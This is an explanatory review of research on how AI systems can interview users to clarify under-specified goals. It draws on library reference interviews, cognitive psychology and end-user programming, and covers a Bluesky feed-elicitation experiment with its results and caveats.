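# Interviewing users about unclear goals before an AI system acts for them

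## Why people give systems incomplete goals

An elicitation interview is a conversation that an AI system holds with a user before it acts, to find out what the user wants. Each question depends on the answers before it. The interview produces a specification, a written statement of the goal that the system then works from. Reference librarians interviewed people about half-formed requests long before language models existed. The practice matters more now because people give AI systems whole tasks in a sentence or two, and those sentences often leave something out.

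Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a toast for a friend. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) uses this request as its running example and describes what the user may want in more detail: a warm speech for a best friend's retirement party, about five minutes long, with some humor and a good wish for the golf course. The same request could also describe a thirty-second wedding toast or a roast among old colleagues. It is under-specified, meaning that it leaves out something the system needs to know to satisfy the user.

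Users sometimes leave out details they already know. Someone who wants a system to write a toast for a friend may know that the host has given each speaker five minutes, but not mention it. A clarifying question, which asks for a single missing detail, will recover it. But the user may also not have decided whether the toast should mention the friend's difficult last year at the firm, and a question can't recover a decision the user hasn't made. In that case the user has a partly formed goal, with some points still unsettled, and may settle them only when the question comes up. Psychologists call a preference formed this way a constructed preference.

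Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, made the same distinction when they sorted 198 published AI systems by the assumptions about users built into each design. They call a detail "underexpressed" when the user has a specific answer in mind but hasn't conveyed it, and "indeterminate" when the user has no answer yet but would still accept some options and reject others. They add a third category, "underconstrained", for details where any reasonable choice will do. Someone who tells an audio tool to add a sound to a scene may not care how loud it is, so the tool can pick a volume and let the user change it instead of wasting time with a question.

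Users sometimes leave out details that they couldn't supply if asked. Ram and colleagues give the example of a parent who wants a camera to raise an alert when a toddler is "getting into mischief". The parent may know exactly what counts as mischief but be unable to list the criteria, so the system accepts example pictures instead.

For a designer, clarifying what a user already means can be hard to distinguish from helping a user decide, because the conversations look alike. One system in the collection asks follow-up questions to clarify an ambiguous instruction about a screen layout, where the user already has a meaning in mind. Another asks them to help a user turn a vague health question into a structured self-experiment, where the user is still working out what they mean. If a system presses an undecided user for a fact, it will probably get a guess, which may then be recorded in the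 specification as a firm requirement. Ram and colleagues found that current systems almost never separate tentative preferences from commitments. However, they coded designs rather than people, since a published description of a system doesn't reveal what its users were thinking, so their taxonomy doesn't estimate how often users are undecided and how often they are merely brief.

The same problem arises in end-user tools, which let non-programmers define how software behaves for them. For example, the social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, and tools such as Skyfeed and Graze let users assemble one from topics, keywords and authors. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tools address the wrong part of the problem, because they help users build a feed but not work out what they want in it. A user can now build a feed of lighthearted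 humor, but may never have considered how much sarcasm it should let through. The researchers call this the "articulation gap" and built an interview to close it, which a later section follows from start to finish.

### The gulf of execution and the gulf of envisioning

Popowski and colleagues describe the two halves with two terms from human-computer interaction. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman introduced the older one, the gulf of execution, in 1986. It is the distance between what a user intends and the actions a system offers for achieving it. For example, someone may want a word in bold but be unable to find the button.

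Norman's model of interaction has seven stages. The user establishes a goal, forms an intention, specifies a sequence of actions and carries it out, then perceives what the system has done, interprets it and compares it with the goal. Subramonyam and colleagues argue that most interface research took the second stage for granted. Designers of a bold button, for example, did not need to know how a user came to want bold text. But forming an intention takes work even for small tasks. To set an alarm, a person has to work out when to leave the house, how long the commute takes and how long it takes to get ready. A well-designed clock makes the alarm time easy to enter but does not help the person work out what it should be.

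A language model accepts almost any sentence as input, which removes much of the gulf of execution, where users know what they want done but lack a way to make the machine do it. Users still have to work out what to ask for. Subramonyam and colleagues call this difficulty the gulf of envisioning, which they define as the distance between a person's initial intentions and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with it. Users facing this gulf have not yet turned a vague wish into an intention clear enough to hand over. Better buttons narrow the gulf of execution but do not help users form that intention.

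Subramonyam and colleagues divide the gulf of envisioning into three gaps. The capability gap is the difficulty of knowing what the task should be. The name is slightly misleading, because the problem is less the model's abilities than the user's lack of a plan for reaching the goal. For example, a person cutting a two-page text to one page would decide along the way which points to keep and which nuances to drop. A user who delegates the job has no occasion to make those decisions. Subramonyam and colleagues compare this with explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one, and so without the reminders that come from doing the task.

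The instruction gap is the difficulty of knowing how to tell the model what you want. A user who has decided on a funny toast still has to choose between asking for a funny one and asking the model to act as the master of ceremonies, and small changes of wording can produce quite different speeches. Of the three gaps, this is the closest to Norman's original, because the user knows what they want but not how to express it. A better model can close much of this gap by interpreting loose wording more sensibly, but no model can look up a decision the user has not made.

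Users also face an intentionality gap, the difficulty of knowing what to expect of the output. Those who state only a goal skip the planning and start by judging a finished text. Without their own idea of what it should be like, they struggle to say whether the model could do better, or how. Norman also described a gulf of evaluation, but it comes from unclear feedback, and designers can narrow it by showing more clearly what the system has done. The intentionality gap can remain even when the output is clear, because a user can easily read a toast and still have no standard for judging it.

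The system could instead skip the interview, write a toast at once and let the user correct it. Subramonyam and colleagues accept that people often do best this way when any adequate toast will serve, since careful planning takes effort. For longer or more important work, they see two drawbacks: each round of reading and re-prompting takes time, and people fixate on the first proposal they see, polishing it instead of looking for alternatives. The researchers suspect that users with the least developed intentions fixate most, which would make a quick draft riskiest for the people who most need help.

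That last point is a conjecture, because the paper builds its theory from earlier cognitive research and its argument about fixation is not based on measurements of people using chatbots. The most suggestive evidence it cites is an old study of artists who drew still lifes. Those who rearranged the objects, handled them and tried other viewpoints made drawings that experts rated more original and higher in quality, and they had more professional success years later. Exploring the problem may have improved the drawings, but better artists may also explore more.

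Subramonyam and colleagues suggest a tool with built-in knowledge of a particular kind of task that detects what a request lacks and prompts the user for it, with questions such as "who is your audience?" This resembles both an elicitation interview and what librarians had been doing for decades.

### The reference interview

A reference interview is the conversation in which a librarian finds out what a visitor needs to know. Robert Taylor, who directed the Center for the Information Sciences at Lehigh University, gave an early systematic account of it in 1968. Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, drew on long taped conversations with special librarians and information specialists, many of whose clients were engineers and scientists. He set out four levels through which a need passes on its way to becoming a request:

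1. The visceral need is an actual but unexpressed need, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction that the person can't put into words.
2. The conscious need is a mental description of an ill-defined area of indecision. Spoken aloud, it tends to ramble.
3. The formalized need is a rational statement of the question in concrete terms.
4. The compromised need is the question as the person finally presents it, recast to suit what they think the library's files can deliver.

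Someone who has to give a retirement toast might at first just feel uneasy about Saturday's party, then tell a colleague that the speech should be personal but not too personal. They might then decide they want two stories that both the family and the office will enjoy, but type only "funny retirement toast".

The fourth level explains why a request can seem more definite than the goal behind it. Visitors who did not know the librarian well tended to open with a definite request, sometimes for one particular publication. One visitor who asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* was working on a broad company proposal about commercial aviation. A request for an address from a directory led to a search on molds. Taylor thought people asked such narrow questions as if they were ashamed to show their ignorance. A system that interviews users only when their requests sound vague would miss these cases.

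According to Taylor, the librarian's skill is to work backward from the compromised need to the formalized one, and if possible to the conscious one, before planning a search. One librarian told him, "My function is to help him decide what it is he wants." Taylor found that librarians look for five kinds of information: the subject, the purpose of the inquiry, the person's background, the fit between the question and the way the files are organized, and the kind of answer the person will accept. He thought the purpose was probably the most critical, because people who could not define what they wanted could often still talk about why they needed it.

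The librarians also relied on feedback. One might pause the conversation to do a brief search, then ask whether the results were what the visitor meant. The visitor's idea of a good answer changed along the way. Another librarian said that having the question in writing "doesn't help one bit", because a written question gives no feedback. This objection may also apply to replacing an interview with a larger text box.

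Taylor is influential, but his evidence is limited. He drew the five kinds of information from professionals' descriptions of their own work, and he cited earlier writing, some of it his own, for the four levels. He wrote that there were no quantitative data on the process. He chose specialist libraries partly because their clients were highly motivated and had some idea of what they would accept, which may not be true of a person trying out a chatbot. The article describes what experienced professionals do but does not test whether their interviews led to better searches.

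In *ASK for Information Retrieval* (ASK stands for "anomalous state of knowledge"), Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) hypothesized that people seek information because they recognize that what they know is inadequate for some problem, and that they generally cannot specify what they need to know. Search systems at the time relied on what Belkin and colleagues call the best-match principle, that the best response to a request is the document whose description most resembles it. This principle assumes that users can state precisely what they need. It also assumes that a request and a document are the same sort of text, even though a document sets out what its author knows and a request is a user's attempt to describe what they don't know.

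The researchers proposed asking people to describe their problem rather than specify the information they were missing. In a design study, they held loosely structured interviews with users, then drew a network of each person's concepts based on which words occurred near each other in their statements. Of 35 people, only two had a state of knowledge for which best-match retrieval seemed suitable. The researchers judged intuitively what would suit each case, so the figure suggests that people rarely have a need in a form ready for searching, but it does not measure how often search engines fail.

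The library model only partly applies here. A library visitor lacks information about the world, while the person with the toast still has to make a decision. The visitor can also partly judge the interview by whether the documents helped with the proposal. Popowski and colleagues raise the lack of such a test as a difficulty for social media feeds, where people often want entertainment and have no outside problem to check the result against. They expect such users to drift further from their first intentions as the conversation goes on. It is harder to tell than at the reference desk whether these users are discovering a goal or acquiring a new one.

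### Why a first description feels complete

People don't add to their incomplete descriptions or ask for help because they can't tell that anything is missing. Popowski and colleagues point to two psychological findings that may explain why they can't tell.

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's belief that they understand something in more detail than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported it in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the effect, describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge, and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four items, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves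 again. Across variations of this procedure, people rated their understanding lower after they had to explain than before.

Goals can also seem clearer than they are. "Informative news" feels like a full description until someone has to say whether a partisan but accurate article belongs in the feed. But Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. A feed is at least somewhat like a mechanism, more so than a toast, because the user has to foresee what a set of rules will do to thousands of posts. The finding supports asking people to spell out how their rules would work, but it provides little evidence about how well they know their own tastes.

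The other finding is the planning fallacy, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named in 1979. People who commit it are confident that their own project will go as planned, even though they know most similar projects have run late. Kahneman and Tversky thought this happens because planners focus on their own project and how they will carry it out, and neglect what happened in comparable ones.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the idea on everyday tasks. In their first study, they telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honors thesis and asked when they would submit it. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5 days, excluding four who had still not finished when the records stopped. Only 29.7% submitted by the date they had predicted. When asked to assume that everything went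 as badly as it could, the students estimated an average of 48.6 days, still about a week short. Students who predicted a longer wait did take longer, but the forecasts were generally too optimistic.

These findings are about completion dates. Popowski and colleagues extend them to descriptions of goals, reasoning that a person imagining a new feed pictures the posts they will enjoy and overlooks the unwanted ones that will slip through. This is plausible and fits well with the explanation in terms of attention, but the findings are not direct evidence that people describe their goals badly, since a student can finish a thesis three weeks late and still have described it well.

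Later experiments by Buehler and colleagues suggest that an interviewer might counter this by asking about past experiences. Students who thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a task talked mostly about their plans and seldom about similar past tasks. When the researchers instructed people to connect relevant past experiences with their current prediction, the optimistic bias disappeared. Outside observers also made more use of a person's past record, though they overestimated how long tasks would take. An interviewer who asks what was wrong with the last feed the user gave up on similarly turns the user's attention from an imagined result to a remembered one. Buehler and colleagues tested this approach only on predictions of completion times.

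## What tools for non-programmers showed about unstated goals

Long before chatbots, researchers studied the trouble non-programmers had building spreadsheets, writing email rules and scheduling their heating. Popowski and colleagues draw on this work to argue that elicitation interviews could be useful well beyond social media. They say the research shows that people often bring partly formed goals to such tools, and that people do better when a tool helps them work out the rest. It supports the first claim fairly well but the second much less, and hardly any of it involves an interview.

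### Requirements that emerge during the work

*The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) reviews more than a decade of research on people who write programs mainly for their own use. These programs include a teacher's grading spreadsheet and a script that a professional developer writes to help with another task. The paper cites a projection that by 2012 more than 55 million Americans would use spreadsheets or databases at work, while fewer than 3 million would program for a living.

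In software engineering, a "requirement" is a statement of how a program should behave in the world, such as that a tax program should turn a person's financial data into a properly formatted return. Professional projects usually have a phase for gathering requirements and writing them down. People who program for themselves rarely do this, partly because the program is only a means to something else they care about. They also have no client to interview. A teacher who builds a grading spreadsheet understands the need better than any analyst could and can change it without consulting anyone, but may never put it into words or even consciously notice it.

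In their survey, Ko and colleagues report that people often don't know their requirements at the start and discover them only while building. Requirements also change for professional teams that use agile methods, but those teams plan for it. Some hobbyists start with no requirements and find out what they want by seeing what a gadget can do. In one workshop, students paired with senior citizens to build simulations about community issues. Their requirements came out of conversation and were then narrowed by the limits of the simulation tool. In the survey's discussion of requirements, this workshop is the closest example to an elicitation interview, although the pairs were working together on a project and no system was asking the questions.

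Vague requirements can cause trouble later. Some people who built websites after Hurricane Katrina favored loose data entry because it gave users the most flexibility. Without checks on what users typed, errors of meaning spread into a new database.

In *DuetUI*, Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) saw goals emerge in much the same way when people worked with language models. They asked 12 people aged 20 to 27 to design an interface for planning a trip and another for moving to a new city. Participants had a chatbot, a tool that turned written descriptions into working mock-ups, a notepad and a drawing canvas, and they thought aloud as they worked. All 12 expressed their goals in phases, starting with a basic wish, then looking at the result and judging how far it was from what they needed. One participant said, "after I see something, I might have different ideas."

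The set-up probably encouraged this, because a tool that produces a mock-up from a sentence makes it easy to try something first and think afterward. A sample of 12 young adults also can't show how common the habit is. But the finding agrees with the older research on very different tools and people.

If people work out what they want by reacting to something, asking questions first is harder to justify, because an interview held before anything exists gives them no real result to react to. Popowski and colleagues accept that preferences often become clear only when a person sees a particular post, and they describe their interview as an abstract form of prototyping, in which examples stand in for the finished feed. How well a description can replace a real result probably depends on the task. Most people can imagine a sarcastic post from a description, but it's harder to imagine using an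 interface that no one has built.

### What simple rules reveal about goals

IFTTT, short for "if this, then that", is a web service that lets users link a trigger in one app or device to an action in another. For example, a rule might put a few dollars into savings every time it rains. Popowski and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis of these rules and conclude that people often write simple ones because they can easily express only those parts of their intentions, not because their goals are simple.

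That analysis covered the 224,590 programs that more than 100,000 users had shared publicly on IFTTT as of September 2015. The programs linked a very broad range of services and devices, apparently to fill gaps in what the products could do on their own. Users often duplicated one another's programs.

These data can't show why the rules were simple. A shared program records a trigger and an action but not what its creator wanted. IFTTT's format at the time paired one trigger with one action, so the rules would have looked simple whatever people wanted. People whose goals didn't fit that format may have given up, and the collection would not include their attempts. People also chose which programs to share, and they may have been more likely to share general ones than rules specific to one household. The duplicates could mean that many people wanted the same simple thing, or that they failed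 to find the existing version.

In an earlier study, participants described online what they wanted a smart home to do, and the researchers found that trigger-action rules could express most of these behaviors. This result partly favors the opposite reading, that many goals may be about as simple as the rules. However, participants could submit only wishes they had already put into words, so the study could not capture half-formed ones.

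Some people know what they want but can't write a rule for it. *How Do End-Users Program the Internet of Things?* gives the example of John, a user who can't define rules for places or things the platform doesn't recognize, such as a friend's car. Interviewing John about his goals wouldn't help, because his problem is the gulf of execution, the gap between what he wants to do and what the platform lets him do. He needs a platform that accepts broader rules.

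IFTTT has since relaxed its format to allow several actions per rule and conditions that limit when a rule runs. A researcher could check whether the same people's rules became more elaborate after the change. If they did, that would show only that the old format had kept people from expressing everything they wanted, which is a different problem from not having decided what they wanted.

### Stating preferences to a language model

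Language models remove most of the limits that a rule format imposes. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, measured how much this helps. They recruited 37 people with no programming experience, mostly undergraduates at two American universities, and asked them to imagine that they ran a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral. Each participant built a filter for unwanted comments in three ways, in random order and with 15 minutes for each:

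- With labels, they marked comments to keep or remove, and a program learned from the marks. It chose the comments it was least sure about as the next ones to show.
- With rules, they listed words and phrases that a comment had to contain, or not contain, for the filter to remove it. The system suggested similar phrases.
- With prompts, they described the comments they didn't want, and a language model applied the description. They could add examples and ask for help with the wording.

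Before using any of these systems, each participant labeled 100 other comments "keep" or "remove". The researchers judged each filter against these labels and recorded its performance every 30 seconds.

Prompts generally produced better filters, and produced them faster. The advantage came mainly from recall, the share of unwanted comments that a filter catches. Precision, the share of removed comments that the participant wanted to remove, was similar for all three methods. Which method participants found easiest to start with depended on their preferences. They found labels easiest when their preferences were intuitive but ill-defined. A person may know an offensive comment on sight but be unable to say what makes it offensive, just as the parent recognizes a toddler's mischief but can't list the criteria. Participants found rules easiest when they had a specific topic or event in mind,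 and prompts easiest when their preferences were general and already fairly clear.

After a good start, people struggled to improve their filters with any of the methods. When they wrote prompts, recall and precision often stopped rising within the first five minutes. Some participants then pasted misjudged comments into their prompts or rewrote the prompts to look like rules. They may have run out of ways to describe what they wanted, or the model may have failed to follow descriptions that were good enough. An interview could help with the first problem but would do little about the second.

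The experiment may also understate how hard it is to write a filter when preferences are unclear, because participants marked 100 comments before they opened the first system. Wang and colleagues assumed that participants already had preferences and simply conveyed them through these marks, although they recognized that criteria can shift and told participants to correct earlier marks if theirs did. Judging the comments may well have settled preferences that were vague at the start, which is part of what an elicitation interview is meant to do. The study is still a good comparison of ways to convey a preference.

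In Bonsai, a tool for building feeds on Bluesky, a language model proposes details and the user corrects them (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, *Bonsai*, 2025). The user first says in broad terms what the feed should contain. The model turns this into a list of possible sources and a set of criteria for including or excluding posts, and the user edits both. The model then scores posts against the criteria, and the user decides how much relevance, recency and popularity count in the ranking.

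The researchers wanted people to state their goals because behavior can be a poor guide to what people want. Most platforms rank posts by how likely a user is to click, like or comment, and this holds people's attention. When Meta tried feeds in roughly chronological order in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. But people report afterward that they did not want to see some of the posts that held their attention. A system that learned a user's goals only from clicks would learn what tempts them, which may be quite different from what they would ask for.

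Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai in a study lasting several weeks. They expressed nuanced preferences, found new content and filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts. Building a feed took more work than they were used to, and while some enjoyed it, others struggled with the mental effort. Having stated their goals, participants expected the feed to follow them faithfully. El Malki and colleagues explored what such a tool makes possible and did not compare it with an interview. Their results also don't show whether participants arrived with detailed preferences or formed some of them while reading the criteria that the model proposed.

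Language models add a difficulty of their own because people don't know what the system can do. In the *DuetUI* study, 11 of the 12 participants met what Xu and colleagues call a gulf of execution, which the researchers traced to a poor understanding of the AI's abilities. Participants doubted that the AI would understand their instructions, and some avoided the drawing canvas because they didn't trust the AI to interpret a clumsy sketch. Much of this fits what Subramonyam and colleagues define as the gulf of envisioning, because writing a good prompt depends on anticipating what the model can do with it. Asking users what they want would not fix this unless the questions also conveyed what was possible. The *DuetUI* participants suggested providing examples to learn from and ways to change the output directly.

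Participants left out other details because they thought them too obvious to mention. One asked for a way to bookmark posts and assumed this included a way to delete the bookmarks. A system that asked about every such detail would quickly become tiresome, and most people would rather it inferred that bookmarks should be deletable.

### Whether help with goals leads to better results

Popowski and colleagues cite the survey by Ko and colleagues for the claim that people benefit from systems that help them gradually refine under-specified objectives. The survey's discussion of requirements supports the idea that objectives are hard to specify, but not that such systems help. Ko and colleagues write that, in general, "research has not attempted to explicitly support requirements capture". They name two partial exceptions, both of which help people find errors in a program they have already built.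 The Whyline lets people ask why their program produced a particular output, and their questions reveal what they had intended. A similar technique lets spreadsheet users ask about a value that looks wrong.

The survey describes a design process that researchers tested on people building websites for themselves. The process used scenarios and concept maps, and the researchers found it useful for orienting people toward particular solutions. However, people who settle on a design sooner may not end up with a better website. Ko and colleagues also warn that people may see little reason to plan because they don't expect to use their programs for long. That expectation is often wrong. Typical corporate spreadsheets double in size and formula content every three years.

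Popowski and colleagues find further support in personal informatics, the study of tools for recording and reflecting on one's own behavior, such as exercise or sleep. They cite two papers, from 2009 and 2010, for the view that people often start with vague or unstable goals and that tools work better when they help people clarify them. They add that tools for changing behavior succeed more often when they help users reflect and form goals gradually than when they depend on users being able to state their intentions at the start.

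If this is right, it is better evidence for the general idea than the IFTTT rules are, because it concerns how well the tools work. But it does not transfer easily to an interview. Someone who tracks their sleep can look at a month of records before deciding what to change, and can revise the goal a month later. An interviewer who asks about goals before the first night of tracking has no records to show. The benefit could come from the records, the time to reflect or the chance to revise, and a short conversation at the start provides at most some of these.

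Xu and colleagues tested an editable interface, rather than an interview, as a remedy for vague goals. Their system breaks a task into parts and builds an interface for it. The user changes that interface directly, and the system treats each change as guidance for its next step. In a study with 24 people, the system made tasks more efficient and was more usable than a baseline system. This supports the idea that software can help people whose goals develop as they work, but it gives no reason to think that questions would have helped them as much as an interface they could edit.

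Popowski and colleagues think interviews are mainly useful when the user has to specify something before the system acts and the result would be too hard to revise afterward. Few of the older tools meet those conditions. A spreadsheet recalculates as soon as someone changes a formula, and a person can usually rewrite a bad email rule in a minute. People could discover their goals by trial and error because each trial took little effort, so their success with these tools is weak evidence of how they would manage when mistakes are hard to fix. Of these studies, only Popowski and colleagues' feed experiment compared an interview directly with a written description. More of the people they interviewed preferred the feed based on the interview than preferred the one they had described unaided.

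## An interview in full: describing a social media feed

The simplest way to ask a language model for a custom feed is to type a description of it. Attie, an app that Bluesky unveiled in March 2026, works this way (The Next Web, 2026). Popowski and colleagues add a conversation with the user before the feed is made. OpenAI's GPT-5 reads the description, asks about points it leaves open and writes a longer specification. GPT-5 then uses that specification to choose and rank posts.

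### How the interview works

The interview has three main stages. The first covers the purpose of the feed: what the user hopes to get from it, what the system should know about their situation and how they want to feel while reading. The second covers topics, including related subjects the user might enjoy and subjects that would spoil the feed. The third covers the qualities of individual posts, such as their tone or whether they report facts or give opinions.

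Questions about purpose come first because people tend to describe feeds by topic and keyword, the controls they know from existing platforms. Asking what a post should do for them helps them notice what those controls leave out. The answers also help the model choose later questions. Someone who wants a food feed for entertainment might be asked about cooking fails and restaurant gossip, but that question would be of little use to someone looking for this week's recipes.

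Popowski and colleagues gave the model a list of things to find out at each stage and some rules for the whole conversation. They told it to ask one question at a time, each answerable in a sentence or two, and to aim for two or three questions per stage. It suggests only options that are common in real posts, because a feed built around a very rare kind would have little to show. It makes clear that users don't need to have a preference, and when they have none, it avoids similar questions.

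After each answer, the user rates how important it is for the feed to follow it, as "mildly preferred", "preferred" or "essential". The model then checks whether the conversation has met the goals of the stage. Normally it moves on when the answers are clear, complete and specific enough. It also moves on if the user wants to or repeatedly has no preference, or if the questions have become repetitive or too specific. Without these exceptions the interview could go on almost indefinitely, since nearly any answer could be more specific.

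Before the interview ends, the user can add anything the questions missed. The model then writes the specification in a fixed format, with the theme and purpose of the feed first, then the kinds of posts that should score high, middling and low. For example, posts that meet the essential requirements but miss some other preferences score between 0.5 and 0.7, and posts the user wants to avoid score 0. The user can correct the specification before the system builds the feed.

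To build the feed, the system first removes posts that are clearly off topic, using a deliberately broad list of subjects. It then scores each remaining post against the full specification. When the researchers combined these steps into one, the model gave high scores to some posts on topics the user had excluded, because the posts met the user's other wishes.

### From a first description to a feed

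One participant in the study began by asking for posts about current events and what was happening in their community. The interviewer asked, "What city or region should 'my community' refer to in the posts?" The participant answered "the northeast ohio area" and rated this "preferred", the middle level of importance.

The final specification described a "neutral, calmly-informing feed of Northeast Ohio current events". It prioritized useful local updates on weather, the economy, new businesses, road work and community events, and allowed state or national news with a clear local impact. The participant liked the resulting feed's local focus and found that it had more relevant content and less about politics. The feed built from their first description had included irrelevant weather alerts.

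The participant presumably already knew which region they meant and had not mentioned it, so one clarifying question was enough to find out. They more likely worked out the neutral tone and the list of local subjects during the conversation.

Another participant had asked for live scores, injury reports and trade rumors without naming a sport. When the interviewer asked which leagues they wanted, they listed the NFL, NBA, MLB and UFC and rated this "preferred" too. Under the resulting specification, the ranking model had to avoid posts about anything else unless they had a clear connection to those leagues. The participant was happy with the result, because most of the first feed had been about soccer. But the interviewer had invited them to list "a few priorities", and they had not marked the answer as essential, so the system had turned a preference into a ban. This suited someone who disliked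 soccer, but a fan of the same four leagues who also enjoyed the occasional Olympic final would have stopped seeing posts about it without being told.

### The experiment

Popowski and colleagues recruited 400 people in the United States who regularly used Twitter/X. Each participant thought of several kinds of feed they might enjoy, chose one and wrote a description of it in their own words. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to be interviewed or to write a second description with some guidance. The guidance covered much the same points as the interview: what participants wanted to use the feed for, which topics they wanted, how they wanted to feel and what they wanted to prioritize or avoid.

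The study included a guidance group because people may do better on a second attempt just from having more time to think. These participants also got a second attempt, along with much of the interviewer's checklist. If their feeds had improved as much as the interview feeds, the conversation itself would have added little.

The system built two feeds for each person from a pool of up to 20,000 Bluesky posts and showed them side by side in random order. Participants rated the top 20 posts in each feed and then said which feed they preferred overall.

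| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interviewed group clearly preferred the new feed (p = 0.004), while the guidance group showed no reliable preference (p = 0.53). In a direct comparison, the interviewed group's preference for the new feed was stronger (p = 0.028). If the conversation added nothing to the guidance, a difference at least this large would occur about 28 times in 1,000. The evidence that an interview works better than a checklist is therefore weaker than the evidence that it works better than an unaided description.

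The posts themselves improved modestly. Interviewed participants liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed, up from 50% in their first feed, and disliked 22%, down from 28%. In a feed of 20 posts, that is about one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked. The guidance group's ratings of individual posts did not change reliably. The interview made the feed worse for 29% of interviewed participants, who preferred the one they had described at the start.

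Many people in the guidance group barely changed their description, and some said their two feeds looked the same. A reminder to think about tone doesn't help much if you have no idea what to say about it. One participant reported, "I also felt afraid that I was getting it wrong somehow." The interviewer offered examples along with its questions, and participants often echoed them or pasted them into their answers. This made answering easier, but it makes it harder to know how much of the specification reflects the user's wishes rather than the model's suggestions.

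The groups also differed in who wrote the final text. A language model wrote the interview's specification and organized it by score, while people in the guidance group used their own wording. Some of the interview's advantage may have come from giving the ranking model better-organized instructions. The researchers could have checked this with a third group, in which a model rewrote each person's typed description in the same format without asking questions.

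The interview took longer than writing from guidance but did not feel like harder work. Participants rated their workload from 0 to 20 on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. The two groups reported similar mental demand and effort. Interviewed participants felt less time pressure (2.8 against 3.9) and less frustration (3.4 against 4.0), and they felt more successful at the task (17.1 against 15.1). A minority complained that the interviewer was slow to reply. However, participants received $11 for about 40 minutes, so they had less reason to mind a long conversation than someone who just wants something to read.

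### Why interviewed participants gave lower ratings

Participants who were interviewed rated all the posts more harshly, including those in the feed they had described before the interview. The researchers assigned people at random, so the first feeds should have been about equally good in both groups. But the odds of a higher rating for a post in the first feed were 1.36 times as high in the guidance group as in the interview group (p = 0.012). Popowski and colleagues think the interview made people more demanding by getting them to consider what they really wanted.

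Researchers who measure people's health or attitudes call this kind of change a response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term to a 1979 education study by Howard and colleagues, in which people rated themselves as more dogmatic after a program meant to make them less so, yet described the program as beneficial in interviews. Howard and colleagues suspected that the program had changed participants' idea of what counts as dogmatic. They proposed also asking people afterward to rate how dogmatic they had been before the program, so that both ratings would use the same standard.

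The feed experiment has a similar safeguard, because each person rated both feeds after the interview. If the interview made people equally strict about both, their preference for the new feed is still meaningful. But comparing the two groups' ratings is misleading, because it could suggest that the interview achieved nothing. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a higher rating were 1.28 times as great for a post in the interview feed as for one in the interviewed group's first feeds. Against the same baseline, the odds were 1.36 times as great for a post in the guidance group's first feeds. Interviewed participants therefore seemed slightly less pleased with their improved feed than the other group was with its first attempt, though the difference is small and could easily be chance.

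The interview may also have made people stricter about the first feed in particular. Someone who has just spent several minutes discussing sarcasm will probably notice every sarcastic post, and the first feed was built without that discussion. If so, people preferred the interview feed partly because the interview had lowered their opinion of the first one. This is hardly a problem for the participant in Ohio, who would have found irrelevant weather alerts annoying without an interview. But for someone who had never cared about sarcasm, the interview might have created both the preference and the dissatisfaction. People may also have judged the first feed more harshly because they saw it next to a better one. The researchers could have measured how much standards changed by having some participants rate the first feed before the interview.

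*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that clarifying questions can make people less critical of an AI assistant's answers. In the experiment, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions about each decision. These participants felt that the assistant understood them better and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including answers that broke a requirement in their instructions.

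Participants were more likely to accept an error if it concerned something the assistant had asked about. For example, the assistant asked whether they wanted to install a smart lock themselves or have someone do it. An answer could follow that choice and still miss the deadline for installing the lock.

Popowski and colleagues had participants rate 40 posts one at a time and gave them a second feed for comparison, while participants in the other experiment could simply accept the answer. Being asked questions may both clarify what people want and make them more confident that they have got it. The workload results fit this explanation, because participants rated their success while the system was still building the feeds. The interviewed group felt more successful before seeing any posts, and became more critical only once they had posts to judge.

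### Over-specification

Over-specification means recording weak or incidental answers as firm requirements, which then rule out results the user would have accepted. Several participants who preferred their first feed seem to have had this problem. They described the interview feed as "extremely repetitive" and the first one as "broader" or "a bit more balanced". One asked for Star Wars posts in both descriptions but got more of them from the short one. Some posts in their interview feed didn't seem related to Star Wars.

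A more detailed request could produce less relevant posts because the supply of posts was limited. If 200 posts in the stock are about Star Wars and each further requirement rules out half of those remaining, only about six are left after five requirements. The other 14 places in a feed of 20 go to posts that miss at least one requirement. The ranking model then has to weigh the user's wishes against one another, and it might score a calm, informative post about another film above an excited post about Star Wars.

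Popowski and colleagues had seen the same problem in an earlier version of the interview, which they tested on 102 people. Of the interviewed participants, 40% preferred the interview feed and 38% preferred their first one, even though they approved of 67% of the posts in the interview feed and 60% in the first. They seem to have liked more of the individual posts without liking the feed as a whole much more. This could happen if the posts were good but too similar, since people notice repetition only when they look at the whole feed.

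The researchers read the interviews of people who disliked the resulting feed and found that the specifications often included relatively unimportant preferences. Many of those who liked their feed had been good at saying when a question didn't interest them. One participant had asked for positive posts that would help them enjoy life and learn, perhaps about new places or interesting ideas. The interview steered toward fashion and ended with 170 words on topics such as the inner workings of high-fashion ateliers. The participant preferred the first feed because it was more positive. They may well have meant everything they said about fashion, but it mattered less to them than their original request, and each point added to a description reduces the weight of the others.

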